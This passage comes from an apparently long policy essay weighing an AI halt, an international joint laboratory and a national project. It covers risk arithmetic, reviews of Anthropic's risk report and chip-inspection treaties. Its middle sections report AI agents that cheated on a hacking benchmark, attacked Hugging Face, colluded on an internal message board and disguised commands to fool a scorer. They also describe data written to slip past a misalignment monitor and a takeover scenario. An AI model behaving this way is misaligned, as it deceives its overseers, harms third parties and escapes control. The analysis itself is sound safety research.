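Supporters of a joint project can reply that its scientists wouldn't be racing anyone. Competition pressures even the more cautious companies to loosen their rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin complained that the latest version of the company's scaling policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. A joint project with no competitors would stay at the frontier even if it stopped for five years.

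A project with a monopoly can still rush. Nobody was racing NASA in January 1986, when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, although engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against it. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew. MAGIC's member states would have given up their own projects in return for a share of the benefits, so they might well lose patience with scientists who kept asking for another year.

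The laboratory could also do research that a strict halt would forbid. In a discussion of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, one reader agreed that a halt might need to last for decades but thought it a mistake to ban AI research, because alignment needs more than years of thinking. Researchers also benefit from computing power for experiments, money, talent, and more capable AI, both as an assistant and as something to study. The reader wanted them to work with the most capable models they could study at very little risk.

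Another participant answered that a halt could still allow large experiments. A team could apply to the international body in charge, which could ask independent researchers whether the computing power was necessary and then provide it. Timing was another problem raised in the same discussion. Any agreement would probably take at least a year, perhaps three, to begin. By then AI might already be as capable as it can safely be, in which case there would be little point in arguing over permission to make it more capable.

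That last point has become more persuasive. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If a halt began today, researchers would have much better AI assistants than if it had begun in 2023, so they would lose less by not training stronger ones.

Researchers under a halt that approves some experiments would do much the same work as those at a joint laboratory that hasn't yet proved anything safe. They would differ mainly in what they expect to happen next. Those at the laboratory would be working towards a more capable model, whereas those under the halt would need a special reason to train one.

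### Whether the laboratory may scale first

The critic assumes that the laboratory will build a dangerous system, while its supporters assume that it will wait. Who is right depends on whether its scientists are allowed to train a more capable model before they have established that it will be safe.

MAGIC's research rule forbids this, so the critic's objection to MAGIC depends on a prediction that governments will bend the rule. That prediction is reasonable, because nobody has defined "provably safe" and the members would be judging a project they had paid for. But a reader who trusts the rule has no reason to think MAGIC would fail like any other developer.

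The objection applies more directly to MacAskill's coalition, whose members could decide to scale without any proof of safety. A national project could adopt MAGIC's rule, but obeying it while China caught up would be much harder than obeying it when everyone else has stopped.

### A worked comparison

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *e* be the chance that a regime holds, *r* the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *R* the risk of the race that takes place otherwise. Then:

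Total risk = *e* · *r* + (1 − *e*) · *R*

The figures in the table are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the strategy documents. *R* is 0.80 if alignment is hard and 0.15 if it is easy. A national project "holds" if the United States gets far enough ahead to finish without a close rival. The chances of holding depend on enforcement and politics, so they are the same whether alignment is hard or easy.

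| Option | *e* | *r* if hard | Total if hard | *r* if easy | Total if easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Joint project | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| National project | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.108 |

For example, the halt's total if alignment is hard is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80, or 0.66.

The ranking when alignment is hard is the reverse of the ranking when it is easy. The total equals *R* − *e*(*R* − *r*), and *R* is the same for every option, so the best option has the largest *e*(*R* − *r*), which is its chance of holding times the risk it removes if it holds. If alignment is hard, this product is 0.14 for the halt, 0.06 for the joint project and 0.03 for the national project. The national project is three times as likely to hold as the halt, but even if it holds, the world is only slightly safer than in a race. If alignment is easy,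 all three would remove between 7 and 10 percentage points of risk if they held, so the one most likely to hold ranks first.

If alignment is hard, the halt beats the joint project as long as the halt has more than about a 9% chance of holding.

The joint project does badly in the hard case because its *r* is set at 0.60 on the assumption that the laboratory will probably scale too soon. Suppose its risk is 0.10 if it obeys its rule, the same as under a halt, and 0.75 if it breaks the rule, the same as for a national project. A risk of 0.60 then implies about a 77% chance that it breaks the rule. If that chance were below about 36%, the joint project would beat the halt. Hard alignment therefore counts against a joint project only to the extent that its members can't be trusted to wait. But a strict rule might make the project less attractive to states that want results. If the project's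 chance of holding fell to 0.2, it couldn't do better than a halt even if it always obeyed the rule.

When alignment is easy, the ranking is fragile and depends almost entirely on politics, because the totals differ by only one or two percentage points. Adding 0.05 to the national project's *r* for the risk of war or lock-in raises its total to 0.138 and puts it last. An ordinary race could also lead to war or dictatorship, so raising only *r* is a little unfair. If *R* rises by 0.05 too, the totals are 0.17 for the halt, 0.155 for the joint project and 0.158 for the national project.

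A failed attempt might also make the race that follows more dangerous, as Martin and colleagues warned about moratoriums. Suppose failure adds 0.05 to the risk of that race, whichever option governments attempted. A halt and a joint project still rank in the same order, whether alignment is easy or hard. But if alignment is easy, the total risk is 0.17 for attempting a halt now and 0.155 for attempting a joint project, both higher than the 0.15 for simply racing. If alignment is hard, the risk of attempting a halt is 0.70, still well below the 0.80 for racing. In that case, failure would have to raise the risk of the race above 0.975 before attempting a halt became riskier than racing.

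Nobody knows whether alignment is hard, so a government has to weigh both cases. With the figures in the table, the halt has the lowest average risk if the chance of hard alignment is above about 17%, and the national project has the lowest if the chance is below that. The joint project never has the lowest, because it is second in both cases and the other two gain more in the cases where they come first. It could come first only if its members were likely to obey the research rule, or if the national project carried an extra risk of war or lock-in.

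### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

Three works from the second half of 2026 bear on how likely hard alignment is, though all concern systems well short of superintelligence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It says that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that undetected severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company still raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document.

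METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

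An argument based on a model's weakness no longer holds once the model gets stronger, which may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November assessment with much more access, again found the risk from the July models low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

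None of this shows that the models are misaligned, only that misalignment has not been ruled out. This also provides very little direct evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so even a perfect argument about the July models might not apply to their successors.

It does suggest that a joint laboratory that took over these models tomorrow couldn't train anything stronger under MAGIC's rule, because an informed guess that the risk is low falls far short of proof. If its members accepted an informed guess instead, the laboratory would probably carry on much as Anthropic does.

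### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many had an impossible task, because the weakness they were meant to use couldn't give them the flag. They looked for ways to cheat and ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

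For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why the agents behaved as they did. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents had turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

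Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way, so they set out to fool the scorer. Most joined the attack to learn how it worked, not mainly to get the answers, and some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something. They also researched how to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts in the sample contained commands that an agent had disguised, apparently as small tests.

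This is good evidence that current training can produce AI that pursues a high score by means its developers would never allow. It also shows how isolation can fail. MAGIC's computers would have no internet connection. That would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents' main message board used a system inside OpenAI, and a joint laboratory would need internal systems of that kind too.

The incident is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over the world. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The investigators couldn't run that model themselves, so they couldn't test whether it would behave differently with other instructions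 or tasks. They covered only one week of activity and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Some people put much of the blame on the test. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one commenter pointed out that about 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym were impossible to exploit as intended. Impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat, and these agents had also been told to hack. This explains why the trouble started there, and better tests would help. But developers will always make some faulty tasks, and a well-aligned agent would report the fault. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

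Cotra is far more alarmed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay. She says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden group inside an AI company within six months. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so "halfway" is an impression, though she has read the evidence closely. A joint project would give inspectors one laboratory to watch instead of several. But if she is right, a hidden group could form there. It would control the most advanced AI in the world, and no other laboratory would have comparable AI to use against it.

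### Training data that passes the screen

AI developers screen their training data for anything that might teach a model to behave badly. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write data that would get past a monitor similar to the ones the company uses and make a small research model misaligned, and they let Claude practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

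The experiment builds on earlier findings about "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. A person who reads that data may see the problem, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues found data that looks harmless to a monitor and still does damage.

The paper describes the experiment as deliberately one-sided. Claude was following instructions and could try repeatedly, the monitor is only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. So the experiment doesn't show that such data arises by accident, or that the same trick would work on a large model.

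Even so, it exposes a difficulty for any plan in which AI helps to align its successors. A joint laboratory might use trusted models to write much of the training data for the next model. If one of those trusted models were secretly misaligned, it could try to pass on its goals in innocent-looking stories, and this kind of screen might not stop it. An American laboratory would face the same difficulty, but an international one could at least take the time to check its data in several independent ways.

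### The optimists' reading

Optimists can accept all these findings and still think alignment is going fairly well. Outside reviewers judged the risk from the July models to be low. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote down what they were doing in words people could mostly follow. Anthropic found the weakness in its monitor by looking for it, and can now use Claude's examples to build a better one.

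*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also provides direct evidence of progress. They had AI systems try to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The systems proposed training methods and data, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures. This is a small-scale version of what Aschenbrenner and MacAskill hope for.

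Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results "early positive signals". The company cautions that its tests only approximate real-world misalignment, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Public tests can already measure the ten failures studied, whereas pessimists worry most about failures that nobody can measure.

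Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that, in work that is hard to check, AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their results look good than at producing good results. A user may think a project is going well and discover much later that it isn't. If the same happens in alignment research, a laboratory could mistake a convincing document for proof that its system is safe.

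A milder view in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* was that current AIs don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. The July agents' attempts to falsify transcripts are evidence against the first claim, even though the agents were trying to fool a scoring program.

Owain Evans, who studies how training changes models' behaviour, takes a position in between. Qureshi reports from a podcast interview that Evans considers today's alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. In one of Evans's experiments, Claude gave a lower chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Such a bias does little harm in a chatbot but could matter enormously in a system that advises governments on whether to let its own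 developer continue.

On Martin's ten-level scale, this evidence counts against the easiest levels. It can't distinguish level 5 from level 9, because those levels differ mainly in what happens when AI becomes much more capable than the people supervising it. In the worked comparison, ranking the national project first requires more than 83% confidence that alignment is easy, even before counting extra risk of war or lock-in. After 2026, that confidence is very hard to justify. The evidence helps much less in choosing between a halt and a joint laboratory that obeys its rule, since both would stop AI at about its current level.

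## Whether a halt or a joint project could be enforced

In the worked comparison, a halt ranked first if alignment is hard, even with a 20% chance of holding. That 20% was invented for the example. The real chance depends on whether governments could detect each other's violations and would act on them, which is disputed even among people who agree about alignment.

MIRI and ControlAI start from the fact that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find, count and inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to cheat on any treaty that nobody can verify, so they would begin with threats of sabotage. Martin and colleagues rank a moratorium as the hardest strategy to persuade governments to adopt, but they also report the argument that its central mechanism is simpler than what the other strategies require. That argument seems right about verification, since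 an inspector can count chips without knowing whether a model is aligned. These claims could all be true, because it may be fairly easy to inspect a data centre but very hard to get permission to enter it.

### How inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the ways countries could check each other's claims about AI. Many of the ideal tools don't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart concluded that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. Relying on access makes verification a political problem, because the sooner states want an agreement, the more intrusion they have to accept.

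Inspectors also have to find sites that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking at satellite images, including infrared ones, and at suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could also check building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

The United States already faces a smaller version of this problem, because it tries to keep advanced chips out of China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assessed methods that the country could introduce within about a year. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. A cheaper method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick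 response proves that the chip is nearby. This method reveals little about chips still in a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald think cheats could probably evade any single method, so they recommend combining several.

Even an on-site inspection can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work, but note that the US export agency has a small budget and outdated technology. A treaty could fund many more inspectors, but they might have to detect deception by a government rather than by smugglers.

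### The agreement MIRI drafted

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the full text of a proposed agreement that takes much of its structure from arms control treaties. They call the numbers in it best guesses. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The council could later admit other powerful states.

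The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and forbid anyone to give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Nobody can recall those models, but governments could stop people from substantially upgrading them. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began.

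Governments would then gather AI chips into declared and monitored buildings. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and most large data centres would stay where they are. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. That is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. It becomes less practical each year as China's chip industry grows.

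Inspectors in the data centers would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would hinder training while leaving chatbots available. Cameras and power meters would help, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

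The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach two limits. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for 10²⁴ FLOP. The times for 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's coalition plan, are those times multiplied by a thousand.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | When MIRI expects to have registered clusters this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
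| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

The last column conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the limit. Governments acting in good faith would probably miss that deadline for the smallest clusters, and this would be a bad start for a treaty between states that suspect each other.

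Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If somebody hid 1,000 of these chips in one place, 1% of the low estimate, the cluster could pass MIRI's limit in 12 days. That would break the agreement but wouldn't produce anything very alarming, because MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level it considers dangerous with 2025 methods. The agreement could therefore survive some cheating in its early years.

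### Research, violations and leaving

The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. A government would struggle to move its best-known scientists to a secret laboratory without anyone noticing. But a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would be much harder to detect.

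A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must approve by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Another version of the text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. That rule is better, but the superpowers are less likely to accept it. Under the November draft, they could still monitor each other with their own spies and satellites, and would have reason for suspicion if the other refused an inspection.

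A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could respond with extra monitoring, sanctions or a demand that the country give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. The attacking member would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The threat of force is believable against a small country, but against the United States or China it creates much the same standoff as MAIM, though with better information and an earlier red line.

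Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let members leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling their large clusters. They acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They mention a stronger safeguard, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave it out of the draft.

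The agreement has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include a research field that has solved alignment problems for years, wide agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Another is a cautious, globally monitored AI project, like the joint project Barnett and Scher suggested after a halt.

### How better algorithms wear down the limits

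The authors concede that their plan would give up useful technology and America's lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say it is hard to predict how well the measures would stop a secret state project. The most important technical weakness for a long halt is that training an equally capable model takes less compute each year.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of a fourfold to eightfold yearly efficiency gain, with wide margins of error, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it would fit under MIRI's limit in about four years with a threefold yearly gain, less than three years with a fivefold gain, and little more than one year with a sixtyfold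 gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains in training efficiency depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, but for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might have been only twentyfold. This makes it less likely that somebody will soon build a dangerous model on a home computer. The finding is much less reassuring about hidden clusters, since a run at MIRI's limit is 100 million times larger than these small runs.

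The restrictions on research are meant to slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. If they cut the yearly gain to 30%, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than 17 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. So a halt lasting decades depends at least as much on restricting research as on counting chips, and research is much harder to inspect.

Cheats could also split their work between many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, a large language model, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. By MIRI's own figures, 100 clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, if dividing the work didn't reduce efficiency. This would be illegal under the draft, which treats chips that work together as one cluster, but enforcing the rule would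 depend on detecting the violation. Nobody knows whether training spread out like this can keep up with frontier training. If it can, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade, according to the review.

The draft lets people keep using existing AI. In August 2025 it assumed that running those models wouldn't obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption has become harder to defend, because by late 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Barnett points out that a model which takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. A halt that began now might therefore need inspectors to monitor how people use finished models, which is a far bigger job than looking for large training runs.

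### What a joint project would need as well

A joint project with a monopoly, like MAGIC, has to stop everyone else from building frontier AI, so it needs most of the same enforcement measures as a halt.

| Task | Halt | Joint project with a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Find and count the world's AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| Check what large data centres are doing | Yes | Yes, including the project's own |
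| Restrict research | Everywhere | Everywhere else, if the compute limit is to last |
| Punish states that cheat or refuse to join | Yes | Yes |
| Decide what a frontier laboratory may build and who shares the results | No | Yes |

A high compute limit is easier to enforce. At 10²⁷ FLOP, only a cluster of around 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit within months, and such a cluster is very hard to hide. MacAskill's coalition would therefore have less to inspect than MAGIC at first, but it would let outsiders lawfully build much stronger models.

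A newly trained frontier model is evidence of a violation under a halt, but not necessarily under a joint project, whose scientists produce such models legally. A member that left the project would also take home people who knew the latest methods, and inspectors can't confiscate that knowledge.

But the laboratory would help enforcement by giving the best researchers somewhere legal to work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills to other governments.

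A halt and a joint project rely on the same inspections, so problems with chip tracking count against both and do little to help choose between them. They favour plans that need less cooperation, such as a national project, but also count against milder plans. Barnett argues that governments that only want to slow AI down or make it safer need largely the same infrastructure as governments that want to stop it, if they want to be confident that others are doing the same. A looser joint project that doesn't try to stop its competitors, like the one proposed for AI bridge powers, avoids most of this enforcement burden but does nothing to end the race.

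### Stopping only when a test fails

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine any model above it at intervals during its development. Work on the model could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case the country concerned would have to pause it. Both the United States and China would have to join, and the rules would ideally cover military models too.

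The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues leaves the compute threshold for the institutes to decide. Earlier proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so the threshold would be hard to negotiate. Unlike Miotti and Wasil, Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international laboratory such as MAGIC. It could exist under their treaty, but it would face the same auditors as a private company.

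The condition delays the most painful part of a halt, since no government has to stop its own companies until somebody can point to a particular danger. Monitoring would still begin immediately, with cloud companies reporting how much compute their customers used and governments tracking chip sales, looking for hidden data centres and admitting inspectors. A country that joined would therefore take on much of the political burden of a halt early, and in return it would be able to stop quickly.

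The plan relies on tests that can recognise danger in time. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Secrecy may also mean that only a country's own institute can run the most thorough tests. American officials would then have to tell their president that the country's best model was too dangerous to develop further, perhaps with China a few months behind. Regular audits during training would catch some problems early, but if an audit finds that a model is already dangerous, nobody can prove that its developer has deleted it. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

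Readers who expect alignment to be moderately hard may accept this risk. But if a system's abilities can increase suddenly, as Martin and colleagues expect at the top of their scale, the trigger will probably come too late.

### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

So far, governments have accepted much less than any of these plans requires. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and joint alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, without which no plan for a worldwide limit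 can work.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can bring governments together but has no power to make them admit inspectors.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs, and pause advanced development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is close to the red line that Hendrycks proposed for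 deterrence and to one of the prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*, so people with different strategies might support it. An American law wouldn't bind China, but it would give American negotiators something to offer in return for a Chinese ban.

A ban also has some public support. Scher and colleagues note that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

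All this is good evidence that a strict treaty was not achievable in December 2026. The US government had shown that it would restrict the release of American models when it saw a reason, but neither superpower had offered to let the other inspect its data centres. The same evidence is much weaker as a guide to what they would do after a frightening accident. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces in the START treaty of 1991.

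The START negotiations took nine years, on and off. A crisis can change leaders' minds in a week, but training inspectors and developing tamper-proof chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the fallback is to switch data centres off and let rivals check that they stay off. Leaders might accept that for a few months in an emergency, but sustaining it for decades would be very hard because people would lose AI services they already use.
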